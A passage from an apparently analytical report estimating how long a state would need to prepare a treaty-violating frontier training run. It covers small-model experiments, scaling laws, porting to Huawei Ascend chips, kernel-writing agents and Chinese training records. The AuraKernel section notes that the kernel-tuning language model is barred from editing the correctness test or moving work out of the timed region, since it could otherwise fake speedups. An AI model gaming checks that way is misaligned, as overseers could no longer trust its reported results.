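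An error rate of one in five does limited harm, because a developer who picks the wrong one of two nearly equal corpora loses little. Chance also contributes to the errors. Across repeated runs with different random starts and data orders, scores for some corpora had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Some abilities are also harder to predict than others. Results from small models were a good guide to which corpus would do best on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but predicting results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, took much more compute.

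Test models can be too small to be reliable. Chen and colleagues found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). For models with 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that models about 370 times smaller than the target tended to predict its behavior poorly.

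Another weakness of the usual test is that developers normally train all the small models with the same learning rate and batch size, as *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out. A good corpus could therefore lose because those settings happen to suit another one better.

Some developers avoid the size problem by briefly training full-size models. Hugging Face chose the data for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, by training models of the same size on 50 to 100 billion tokens, according to *SmolLM3*. The final run used 11.2 trillion tokens. To test design choices, Hugging Face mostly trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025).

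### Extrapolating with a scaling law

A ranking shows which option is better, but not how good the large model will be or how large it should be. For that, developers train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and a describe how quickly a larger model reduces the loss, and B and b do the same for more data. Developers estimate all five constants from their small runs.

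The best-known values come from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens should then have a loss of

1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.342 = 2.386

The example run has 1.4 trillion parameters and 35 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.030 + 0.066 = 1.786.

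This extrapolation covers a factor of 500,000 in compute, so small errors in the constants matter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The table compares the predictions from the two sets of constants. Its last row shows a model with half as many parameters and twice as many tokens, which takes the same compute.

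| Parameters | Tokens | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.386 | 2.372 |
| 1.4 trillion | 35 trillion | 1.786 | 1.869 |
| 0.7 trillion | 70 trillion | 1.783 | 1.872 |

The two sets of constants give predictions that differ by 0.014 for the small model and 0.083 for the large one. They also give different answers about which large model is better, though the difference is so small that either choice would be fine. A state would have to fit its own constants in any case, because they depend on the corpus, the tokenizer and the model design.

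Loss is also only indirectly related to what a government wants from the model. Magnusson and colleagues used a second formula to predict test scores from loss, and tried eight versions of the whole procedure for choosing between corpora. None made better choices than ranking the corpora at one small size with the same compute. Scaling laws are therefore more useful for choosing the model's size and for checking during the large run that the loss is falling as expected.

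### Carrying settings over to the large model

Developers search for the best learning rate on a narrower model, then calculate the settings for the full-size one. To search on the full-size model, they would have to start the expensive run many times.

Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the n units in the previous layer by parameters called weights, then adds up the results. Adam, the usual method for calculating corrections, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If these changes all push the sum in the same direction, it changes by about n times the learning rate. When layers are eight times as wide, the learning rate therefore needs to be an eighth as large for the sum to change by the same amount. The weights start as random numbers, and the variance of the sum is proportional to n times the variance of the weights, so the weights' starting variance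 should also be an eighth as large.

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese delivery company Meituan used these rules for a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan searched for settings on a model with a width of 768 and transferred them to one eight times as wide, at 6,144. It left the settings for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, unchanged. The number of weights in a hidden layer grows with the square of the width, so each trial on the narrow model took roughly 1/64 of the compute per token.

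The rules don't cover every setting. Meituan kept the depth and batch size the same in both models. Ai2 calculates the batch size and learning rate for its test models from their size, using formulas from earlier research.

### When small results do not hold

Meituan's developers warn that a design that works well in a small model may work badly in a large one, and the reverse. One of their examples is epsilon, a tiny constant in Adam. Adam divides each correction by its typical recent size plus epsilon, which prevents division by zero. The corrections shrink as models grow, and once they are about as small as epsilon, epsilon dominates the divisor and the model learns poorly. In tests on models of up to 400 million parameters, Meituan saw the loss rise quickly at that point. It set epsilon to 10⁻¹⁶, far below the common value of 10⁻⁸.

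Another problem was in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to each other. The variance of some of its inputs grew with the width of the whole model, while the variance of others depended on smaller internal dimensions. Changing these dimensions could therefore unbalance the inputs and make training unstable. Meituan fixed this by multiplying some of the inputs by a constant calculated from the dimensions.

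The data can cause similar surprises, such as the reversal that Mohri and colleagues found between filtered and unfiltered text.

Developers guard against such reversals by testing changes at several model sizes. When Meituan rearranged its model's layers so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, it compared the old and new designs in models with 16, 20 and 193 billion total parameters. The loss curves were almost identical at each size, so the change was probably safe for the full model.

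Some problems still appear only in the final run. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the way through. A restart at the same point in the example run would add about ten days, plus the time needed to find the problem.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Small runs use a lot of compute in total. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses to produce a model. Developers would then need a large cluster for many months, even if the final run took only one or two months.

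The best figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares companies' total R&D spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
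|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain because OpenAI's spending comes from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to estimate the size of most of OpenAI's training runs. The shares also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

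Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). This more recent figure supports the general picture, but it combines experiments with final runs.

If a state needed four times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, the experiments would add 440 days to the 110-day example run on the same 100,000 chips, making them by far the longest step in a breakout. But that ratio is a poor estimate for a state that only wants one model, because these companies' R&D spending also covers synthetic data, basic research and models they never released, and much of it goes to finding improvements that nobody has found before.

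SmolLM3 may be a better guide to the minimum. Its experiments and debugging took over 160,000 chip-hours, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*. The final run used 384 chips for 24 days, or about 221,000 chip-hours, which was nearly 60 percent of the combined total. Hugging Face started from a proven design and had already trained two earlier generations of the model.

Developers can run hundreds of the experiments side by side on separate groups of chips, while the final run needs one large cluster. Cunningham notes that China could use its less common domestic chips for the experiments and keep its large, uniform clusters for the main run. A state could also spread the experiments over years. One percent of the compute in the example run would be enough for 5,000 test runs of the size Ai2 used, each far below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty discussed earlier.

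Calendar time depends more on the number of rounds, because developers have to read one set of results before choosing the next tests. If each round took a week, ten rounds would take ten weeks however many chips the state had.

A shortage of chips would matter more to a state trying to find new methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. With these exponents, which are only one plausible choice, cutting compute to a tenth while keeping the same researchers would slow progress to about 35 percent of its former speed.

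### How much a newcomer can copy

A newcomer can avoid much of this work by copying. According to Hugging Face, the developers of Kimi K2, a leading Chinese open model, started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama. A developer who trained such a design unchanged would probably get a decent model if the data were good. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Many exact settings are public too, including Meituan's transfer rules and its value for epsilon.

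Copying can also work when the original developer publishes little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

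However, Epoch AI doubts that copying can replace most experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If copying saved a lot of work, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's final-run share to about 12 percent, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research on video. Both companies also have to compete with new products, so their spending doesn't show the minimum a state would need if it copied an existing model.

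The better argument for experience is that published recipes leave out most of what went wrong. Hugging Face says that people learn to train models by doing it, and that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. It also reports that a subtle bug in the software that splits the model across chips damaged its own training. A newcomer with a perfect list of settings could make the same kind of mistake and might take longer to notice.

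This gets worse with scale. By the usual formula, training LongCat-Flash took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the example run would apply its recipe with over 90 times as much compute. A sensible newcomer would first train a model with about 1 percent of the full run's compute. That would take the whole cluster little more than a day if everything worked, but if something failed, finding the cause could take weeks. This test would also exceed the draft treaty's limit, so a state that obeyed the treaty until it decided to break out would have to run the test after that decision.

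A state that wants to match a known model can probably skip most of the experiments by using public recipes. China also has several teams with experience of large runs, so it might need only two to four weeks to confirm a recipe on its chosen corpus and chips. A state without such a team might need three to six months and would be much more likely to have to restart the large run. These are rough guesses, since no developer has published how long it would take to repeat its work from the public record alone.

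## Porting the training software to chips other than Nvidia's

Most published recipes come with software written for Nvidia's GPUs. A state that has to train on Huawei's Ascend chips needs to get this software running, check that it still calculates the same thing, and make it fast. It can keep most of the model code, which describes the network and contains little that is specific to the chip. The changes are mainly in the software layers between that code and the hardware.

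### The layers of the software stack

Developers write model code in a framework, which turns it into a sequence of operations. The framework also adds the operations that calculate the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter. The table shows the framework and the layers below it.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Turns model code into operations and gradients | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch-npu adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
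| Parallel-training library | Splits the model and the data across chips | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed-LLM |
| Communication library | Moves results between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Compiler | Merges operations and generates kernels for them | torch.compile | CANN's compilers |
| Kernels | Carry out the operations on the chip | Nvidia's libraries, or the developer's own kernels in CUDA or Triton | CANN's operator library, or the developer's own kernels in AscendC or Triton-Ascend |
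| Driver and firmware | Start kernels and control memory and clock speed | Nvidia's driver | Huawei's driver and firmware |

Engineers call an operation such as attention or normalization an operator. One operator may need several kernels.

Kernels account for much of the difficulty. An Ascend chip has a matrix unit for large multiplications and a vector unit for simpler arithmetic. Programmers have to move data explicitly between several small on-chip memories and keep both units supplied. An Ascend operator therefore has two parts, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues at Huawei, 2026). A program on the server's ordinary processor decides how to cut the data into tiles, and a kernel on the chip loads and processes them. An engineer who changes one part often has to change the other.

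### Making the code run

*Intern Lumina U2*, by Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), describes a port in unusual detail. The model, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works with text, images, video and 3D objects. It has 16.9 billion parameters, about 1.4 billion of them active. The developers trained it on 1,024 Ascend 910B chips and did a smaller comparison run on 192 Nvidia GPUs.

The developers began the port with one line of code that redirects PyTorch's CUDA calls to the Ascend software, so they didn't have to rewrite each mention of CUDA in the model files. The redirect wasn't enough for the part of the model that produces images, because that part relied on FlashAttention, a popular library of attention kernels for GPUs, which has no Ascend version. The developers rebuilt that part with Ascend's own kernels.

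The mixture-of-experts layers were harder to port. Such a layer sorts tokens by expert and multiplies each group by that expert's parameters. The GPU version does this with a Triton kernel. CANN has a kernel that does all the experts' multiplications together, but only for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. That is enough to run a finished model, while training also needs a backward pass to calculate the gradients.

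If X is the input to an expert, W its parameters and Y = XW its output, the backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the output, and calculates

gradient of the input = G × Wᵀ

gradient of the parameters = Xᵀ × G

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Each of these takes as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, which is why the training formula counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the prediction and 4 for the correction. Yu and colleagues wrote the backward pass themselves by calling the same kernel twice more with rearranged inputs.

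These gaps produce error messages, but two differences in the attention kernel would have changed the results without producing any. One concerns the mask, a table that specifies which tokens may influence which others. In PyTorch's standard attention function, "true" means that a token may have an influence, while in the Ascend kernel it means that the token may not. A developer who passed the mask on unchanged would give the model the information that the mask was meant to hide.

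The Ascend kernel also has a mode for sequences of different lengths, but this mode ignores the mask. Developers like to pack several short samples into one long sequence to save space, so they could easily use this mode by mistake. The Lumina team used the ordinary mode instead.

Memory was the tightest limit. The developers discarded many intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculated them when the backward pass needed them. They also released unused memory every 20 steps instead of every 100, because samples of varying length left memory fragmented. The Ascend version did have an advantage in running the finished model, because it could load the experts' parameters as stored, while the GPU version first had to split them and make a second copy.

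Software that runs finished models is easier to port than training software, but porting it can still take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes moving two such systems to Huawei's Ascend chips, one that used a language model to grade answers and one that tested models on medical images. The paper calls the move "far from a recompile". It attributes the failures to the chip, the compiler, the operator library and Huawei's plug-in, not to the models, and notes that the problems are hard to find in the documentation.

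### AI agents that write missing kernels

Writing kernels is an obvious job for AI agents, but language models have had far less Ascend code than CUDA code to learn from. Pan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models wrote a working kernel at the first attempt 44 to 53 percent of the time in CUDA, but at most 2.1 percent of the time in AscendC, Huawei's language for kernels.

The Huawei team's system, CAKE, does much better by giving existing models reference material and letting them test their work. It turns a request into a precise specification and writes a simple PyTorch version that defines the correct answers. It then chooses one of four methods of generating Ascend code, based partly on which has worked for similar operators. It builds and installs the operator, compares its results with those of the PyTorch version and measures its speed. If a test fails, the agent returns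 to the stage that probably caused the problem.

On 53 operators for the Ascend 950PR, CAKE's results passed all 1,060 standard test cases and 4,167 of 4,240 hidden ones, and ran 1.33 times as fast as the baseline on average. The 73 failures could be unimportant or very serious for training, because a run uses the same few data shapes over and over. An operator that fails on one of those shapes would affect every step, but failures on other shapes would not matter. Engineers would have to test the exact shapes in their own model.

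Fused operators, which combine several calculations, seem to be the hardest. Pan and colleagues report that an earlier agent, AgenticCANN, succeeded with only 56 percent of them, compared with 90 to 100 percent of normalization operators and operators that process each number separately. New model designs often need fused operators to run at a reasonable speed.

### Making the numbers agree

Code that runs may still calculate the wrong thing. Engineers can't simply require identical results from both chips, because correct programs differ slightly too. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, which gives

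(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and use different approximations for functions such as exponentials, so their results differ slightly. Engineers have to tell these harmless differences from errors caused by mistakes in the ported software.

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a procedure for checking the accuracy of operators on Ascend chips. China Telecom and Huawei used these chips and MindSpore software to develop the TeleChat3-MoE models, which have between 105 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. The developers first compare each operator's output with the same calculation on an ordinary processor, normally in 32-bit arithmetic. The tolerance rises with the number of additions the operator makes, because rounding errors build up. For 16-bit operators, they suggest 0.004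 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.2 for 200,000.

A correct operator can still fail such a test if an input is extreme. The developers had this problem with an operator that multiplies a list of numbers. Its backward pass divides by an input, so a value close to zero turned an acceptable rounding error into a large one. They now set a minimum magnitude for inputs during testing.

The next step is to compare whole models. The engineers give both platforms the same starting parameters, data, tokenizer and settings, and switch off sources of randomness. They begin with a tiny model on a single chip and look at when the results part ways:

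- If the loss differs at the very start, the fault is probably in the forward pass, because training hasn't changed any parameters yet.
- If the starting loss agrees but a difference appears after the first backward pass, the fault is probably in the gradients or the optimizer, the program that applies the corrections.

If the tiny model gives the same results on both platforms, the engineers add chips, split the model and make it larger until the difference reappears. They then save the intermediate numbers from both platforms and look for the first place where they differ.

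The TeleChat team used this method before a run on thousands of chips, when the loss on two platforms diverged. The starting loss matched, but the results after the backward pass did not. The loss diverged because the two frameworks differed in how they applied weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large.

Such an error can be almost invisible at first. The main settings for Intern Lumina U2 included a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, with some parameters exempt from the decay. At these values, weight decay shrinks a parameter by 1/100,000 of its current size at each step. If the software wrongly applied it to the exempt parameters, they would shrink to about 37 percent of their original size over 100,000 steps, unless the gradients counteracted the decay.

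Splitting a model across chips introduces errors of its own, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3. Liu and colleagues list typical ones for each way of splitting the work:

| Method | What each chip gets | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the data | The chips fail to combine their gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the parameters in each layer | The loss or gradients are too large because the software forgot to divide by the number of parts |
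| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Gradients from successive small batches add up incorrectly |
| Sequence parallelism | Part of each long text | Tokens get the wrong position numbers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens go to the wrong expert, or their results come back in the wrong place |

Large runs combine several of these methods, so the team repeats the comparison whenever it changes the combination.

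The procedure needs a version that engineers already trust, to compare results against. An ordinary processor is good enough for single operators and very small models. For anything larger, a state would want at least a few GPUs or saved results from them, but it wouldn't need many GPUs because most of these tests use small models.

### Raising MFU on Ascend chips

A correct port can still be very slow. *SLAI T-Rex*, a July 2026 report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 11.67 percent with a public training recipe, and the team raised it to 34.22 percent. This was for post-training, but the forward and backward passes the team tuned are much the same in pretraining.

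The difference in MFU would greatly affect how long a breakout takes. According to figures in *TrainBridge*, a study of AI-assisted tuning by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a 910C has about 76 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. On 100,000 such chips, running 90 percent of the time, the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 435 days at the lower MFU and 148 days at the higher one. These estimates assume that a cluster of that size could reach the same MFU as the team's much smaller one.

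The team first measured how the chips spent their time and found that communication between chips took up 52 percent of the time spent running kernels. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for nearly half of this communication time, pipeline parallelism for more than a third, and expert parallelism for only 14.5 percent.

Limited memory caused much of the tensor-parallel communication. Each 910C has 64 gigabytes, so a straightforward setup had to split each layer across four chips, which then constantly exchanged results. The team split the attention layers across only two chips and stopped splitting individual experts.

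In pipeline parallelism, a chip sits idle while it waits for the chips that hold earlier layers. The team shortened these waits by giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. A schedule that works well on one cluster can be a poor choice on another. The team rejected a schedule called DualPipeV, whose main advantage is that it runs expert communication at the same time as calculation, because expert communication was only a small part of the problem and DualPipeV would have needed more memory than the chips had to spare.

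The team also reduced idle time in the mixture-of-experts layers. The software can't send tokens to their experts until the model has assigned them. One shared expert processes every token regardless, so the chips now run that expert during the wait.

Another group of changes used the server's ordinary memory. Adam, the optimizer, keeps three 32-bit numbers for each parameter: a precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. For this model they take up

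1.6 × 10¹² parameters × 3 numbers × 4 bytes = 1.9 × 10¹³ bytes

or about 19 terabytes, as much as the entire memory of 300 chips. The team stored these numbers in the servers' memory and brought them to the chips in pieces. While a chip updates one piece, the next is already on its way in and the previous one is on its way back, so the transfers cost little time. The free space on the chips allowed larger batches and less recalculation.

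### Slow attention kernels and AuraKernel

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses sparse attention. For each token, a small component selects the most relevant parts of the preceding text, and the model attends only to those. This greatly reduces the arithmetic for long texts, but it replaces large, regular multiplications with many small lookups at memory locations that depend on the data.

Ascend chips handled these lookups badly. The backward kernel for sparse attention alone took 16.9 percent of calculation time, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary matrix multiplication. The vector unit was doing arithmetic for only about 9.5 percent of the kernel's running time, and most of the rest went to moving data and working out addresses, so a faster matrix unit would have done little to speed it up. The kernel that multiplies the experts' parameters kept the matrix unit busy more than 95 percent of the time.

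The team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to speed up kernels that already worked. It first chooses the tile sizes with a mathematical model of the chip. Loading, calculating and writing back overlap, as on an assembly line, so the slowest stage determines the speed. AuraKernel therefore looks for the tile sizes that minimize

max(loading time, calculation time, address-handling time, writing time)

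For ordinary matrix multiplication, this step alone reduced the running time by 6.55 percent.

A language model then edits the kernel repeatedly. After each edit, AuraKernel compiles the kernel, checks its results and measures its speed on a real chip. It keeps an edit only if the kernel is correct and at least 2 percent faster, since smaller differences could be noise. If a series of edits brings no improvement, it returns to an earlier version and tries something else. It also stores successful edits for use on other kernels. The model can't change the correctness test, and the rules forbid it to move work outside the part of the program that AuraKernel times. Without these restrictions, the model could make a kernel look faster without saving any time.

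For sparse attention, most of the improvement came from removing repeated work. The parts of the text selected for neighboring tokens overlapped by about 99.8 percent, but the original kernel fetched them again for every token. The new version handles several neighboring tokens at once. The backward kernel became 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

AuraKernel also made 14 simpler operators 2.06 times as fast on average. One normalization operator became 11.9 times as fast. Its original version had processed the data in a slow loop that left the vector unit mostly idle.

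The team separately merged many small kernels into larger ones. A single training step launched 206,503 calculation kernels, and 58 percent of them finished in less than 20 microseconds. Many only copied numbers or converted them to another format. Each kernel read its data from the chip's main memory and wrote the result back, and the next kernel then had to read it again. A merged kernel keeps the intermediate results close to the arithmetic units. In the seven parts of the model for which the report gives figures, merging and rewriting kernels cut the time per step from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds, out of about 40 seconds of calculation.

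The sparse-attention result sounds more important than it was. Making a kernel that takes 16.9 percent of calculation time 1.24 times as fast saves only

16.9% × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.24) = 3.3%

Merging saved about 17 percent. Together, these savings are far too small to explain an almost threefold gain, especially since calculation was only about half of the chips' work. Most of the gain probably came from splitting the model better and freeing memory.

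The team reported training the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 chips without a numerical failure. This test of stability was much shorter than a pretraining run.

### Tuning that needs the whole cluster

Engineers can write and test kernels on a few chips, but a few aren't enough for choosing how to split a model across thousands. The methods for splitting it affect each other, and a small test doesn't show all the communication between chips.

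Liu and colleagues estimate that manual tuning took about seven days for the 438-billion-parameter TeleChat3 model. Each candidate configuration needed a 30-minute test to see whether it fitted in memory, and promising ones needed an hour on thousands of chips. The engineers often had the cluster for only four hours at a time. The team then wrote a program that estimates memory use and speed, discards most candidates and calculates the best arrangement of layers for the rest. This reduced the work to half a day. On 4,096 chips, the program's configuration took 39.97 seconds per step, compared with 40.08 for the best manual one.

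The same team found problems outside the training software. Ascend chips lower their clock speed to save power when they appear to be idle. The firmware detected idleness from how long operators ran, and the many short operators in a mixture-of-experts model triggered the power-saving mode during training. Adjusting the firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30 percent on 4,096 chips. Reserving processor cores for the training program, so that monitoring software couldn't interrupt it, added another 10 to 15 percent on large clusters.

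These fixes would be difficult without the manufacturer's help. Huawei employees helped write the report, and a Chinese project could expect similar support. A state that had bought or smuggled in foreign chips might have to use the slower firmware.

### TrainBridge

Chen and colleagues tested how much an AI agent could speed up ported training programs within hours. Their main benchmark is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Competitors have submitted increasingly fast programs. An automatic tool first moved these programs to eight Ascend 910C chips, and the researchers required every tuned version to reach the same loss at the same training step.

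The table shows the results for the fiftieth program in the series. The times for the two agents are averages of three 12-hour attempts.

| Version | Training time | Compared with the compiled H100 version |
|---|---|---|
| H100, with compiler | 128 seconds | 1.0 |
| H100, without compiler | 338 seconds | 2.6 |
| Ascend, first port | 563 seconds | 4.4 |
| Ascend, after a generic coding agent | 419 seconds | 3.3 |
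| Ascend, after TrainBridge | 283 seconds | 2.2 |

The compiler explains much of the original gap. On the GPUs, PyTorch's compiler merged operations and removed unnecessary ones, which made training 2.6 times as fast. The Ascend compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program. Against the uncompiled GPU version, the first port was only 1.7 times slower, and the chips' difference in peak speed would account for a factor of about 1.3 of that.

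TrainBridge compares the GPU program before and after compilation to find which operations the compiler merged or removed. The agent then looks for the same waste in the Ascend program and rewrites that code to suit the chip. For example, one operation made several unnecessary copies while shifting part of the attention data by one token. The GPU compiler removed the copies, and when the agent did the same on Ascend, the operation's running time fell from 2.60 milliseconds to 0.51.

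The agent then measures the new program and works on whatever is still slow. In a separate trial, copying the compiler's ideas cut the time from 563 to 300 seconds in about four hours, and further measurement and tuning cut it to 285. An agent that only measured and tuned, without the compiler's evidence, only got the time down to about 334 seconds in 12 hours. The generic agent made plenty of valid changes, but many of them saved no time.

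Chen and colleagues also tuned 27 programs from the contest, with up to 18 hours for each. On average, this cut the Ascend versions' running time from 4.0 times that of the GPU versions to 2.0 times. The gap was smallest for the oldest programs. The second program in the series went from 2.0 times to 1.2, and the fiftieth from 4.4 to 2.0. Between those two, competitors had increasingly adapted the programs to Nvidia's hardware and software, and a simple port loses much of the benefit. A frontier developer's highly tuned code would probably lose speed in the same way.

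The gains extended to four programs outside the contest, including a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and two image classifiers. Eight hours of tuning reduced their average gap from 2.8 times to 1.5 times.

None of these tests used more than eight chips, so they provide no evidence about communication between servers or failures in a cluster of thousands of chips. Those problems caused much of the difficulty in *SLAI T-Rex* and TeleChat3. TrainBridge also needs a working GPU version that a good compiler has already optimized, so it could help a state that copies an existing design, but not one that develops a new design directly on Ascend.

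### How much labor the agents replace

Agents are well suited to speeding up kernels, because a computer can check whether a kernel is correct and measure how long it takes to run. Tuning the 27 programs one after another at 18 hours each would take 20 days, while 27 agents working in parallel, with eight chips each, could finish in 18 hours. A state could tune dozens of kernels this way, and a team short of Ascend specialists would benefit most.

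Agents help less when nobody has written a suitable test. An agent that passed the attention mask on unchanged would produce a program that ran without errors and might report an unusually low loss. To catch the mistake, a person or another agent would have to know what the correct program should do. Comparing the port with a trusted version is therefore more important when agents do the porting.

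The agents also need a language model that the state can still use after the breakout. TrainBridge, by researchers based in China, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-SOL for its main tests. A state that expects to lose access to foreign services would have to finish the porting before that happens or use models that run on its own chips.

### The comparison with AMD

Porting to AMD's chips is easier than porting to Huawei's. AMD provides a tool that translates CUDA code into HIP, AMD's own language, and most translated programs run with few manual changes. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. AI agents compiled the translated code, read the error messages and corrected the code until it worked. When AMD had no equivalent of a rarely used CUDA library, the agents wrote a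 substitute.

The translated programs were still slower than they could have been. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can waste part of an AMD chip. Meta and AMD rewrote kernels and changed the models to use the MI350X's larger memory. These changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the direct port, and the AMD chips averaged 101 percent of the B200's speed. The two chips have almost the same peak speed, but Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts and let the MI350X draw 1,000.

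Companies have trained language models on AMD chips too. Meta has used more than 2,000 MI350X chips to do so. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes how the US company Zyphra trained its ZAYA1 model on 12 trillion tokens with AMD's older MI300X. Zyphra wrote its own kernels for the optimizer, normalization and other operations.

Meta began running finished models on AMD chips in 2024 and published its report on large-scale training in October 2026. Those two years are a poor guide to how long a breakout project would need. Meta had plenty of Nvidia chips and no reason to hurry, and it had to support many different recommendation models. A state would need to port only one model, but to chips whose software differs from Nvidia's much more than AMD's does.

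## What large training runs on Chinese chips have shown

The record of large runs since 2025 is the best evidence of whether a Chinese cluster could keep running through weeks or months of pretraining, which tests on eight or 128 chips can't show. The record is patchy because developers readily publish the size of a model but seldom say how long the run took or how often it stopped.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

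The best-known attempt to train a large model on Chinese chips failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to the news site Mugglehead, reports attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow communication between chips and shortcomings in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. The reports did not give the number of chips, the size of the model or the point at which the attempts failed, so it is hard to judge how close DeepSeek came to succeeding.

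The way Huawei distributed CANN probably made things worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, Huawei supplied it mainly as precompiled packages until early August of that year, when it released the software as open source. DeepSeek writes much of its own low-level software, and its engineers would have found it hard to trace a fault through code they couldn't read.

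In September, the Taipei Times (2025) cited a report that DeepSeek was still using Huawei's chips to train some models while keeping Nvidia's for its largest ones.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei itself had already completed a large run by then. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), published in April of that year, describes a model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips:

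6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.32 × 10¹³ tokens) = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Huawei reached a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of over 50 percent. If each chip had half the peak speed of a 910C, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

This model has 94 layers, and very deep models tend to suffer loss spikes, sudden jumps in the error that can do permanent damage. Huawei rescaled each layer's output according to the model's depth and started from smaller random parameters, and the spikes disappeared. Chips also lost time waiting for each other in the pipeline. Better scheduling cut this idle time from 30 percent to 7 percent.

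A month later, Huawei described a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Such models are harder to train efficiently because the chips constantly send tokens to each other's experts. Huawei started with an MFU of 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips and raised it to 30 percent on about 6,000. The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or 126 billion a day. At that speed, training on the earlier model's 13.2 trillion tokens would take 105 days.

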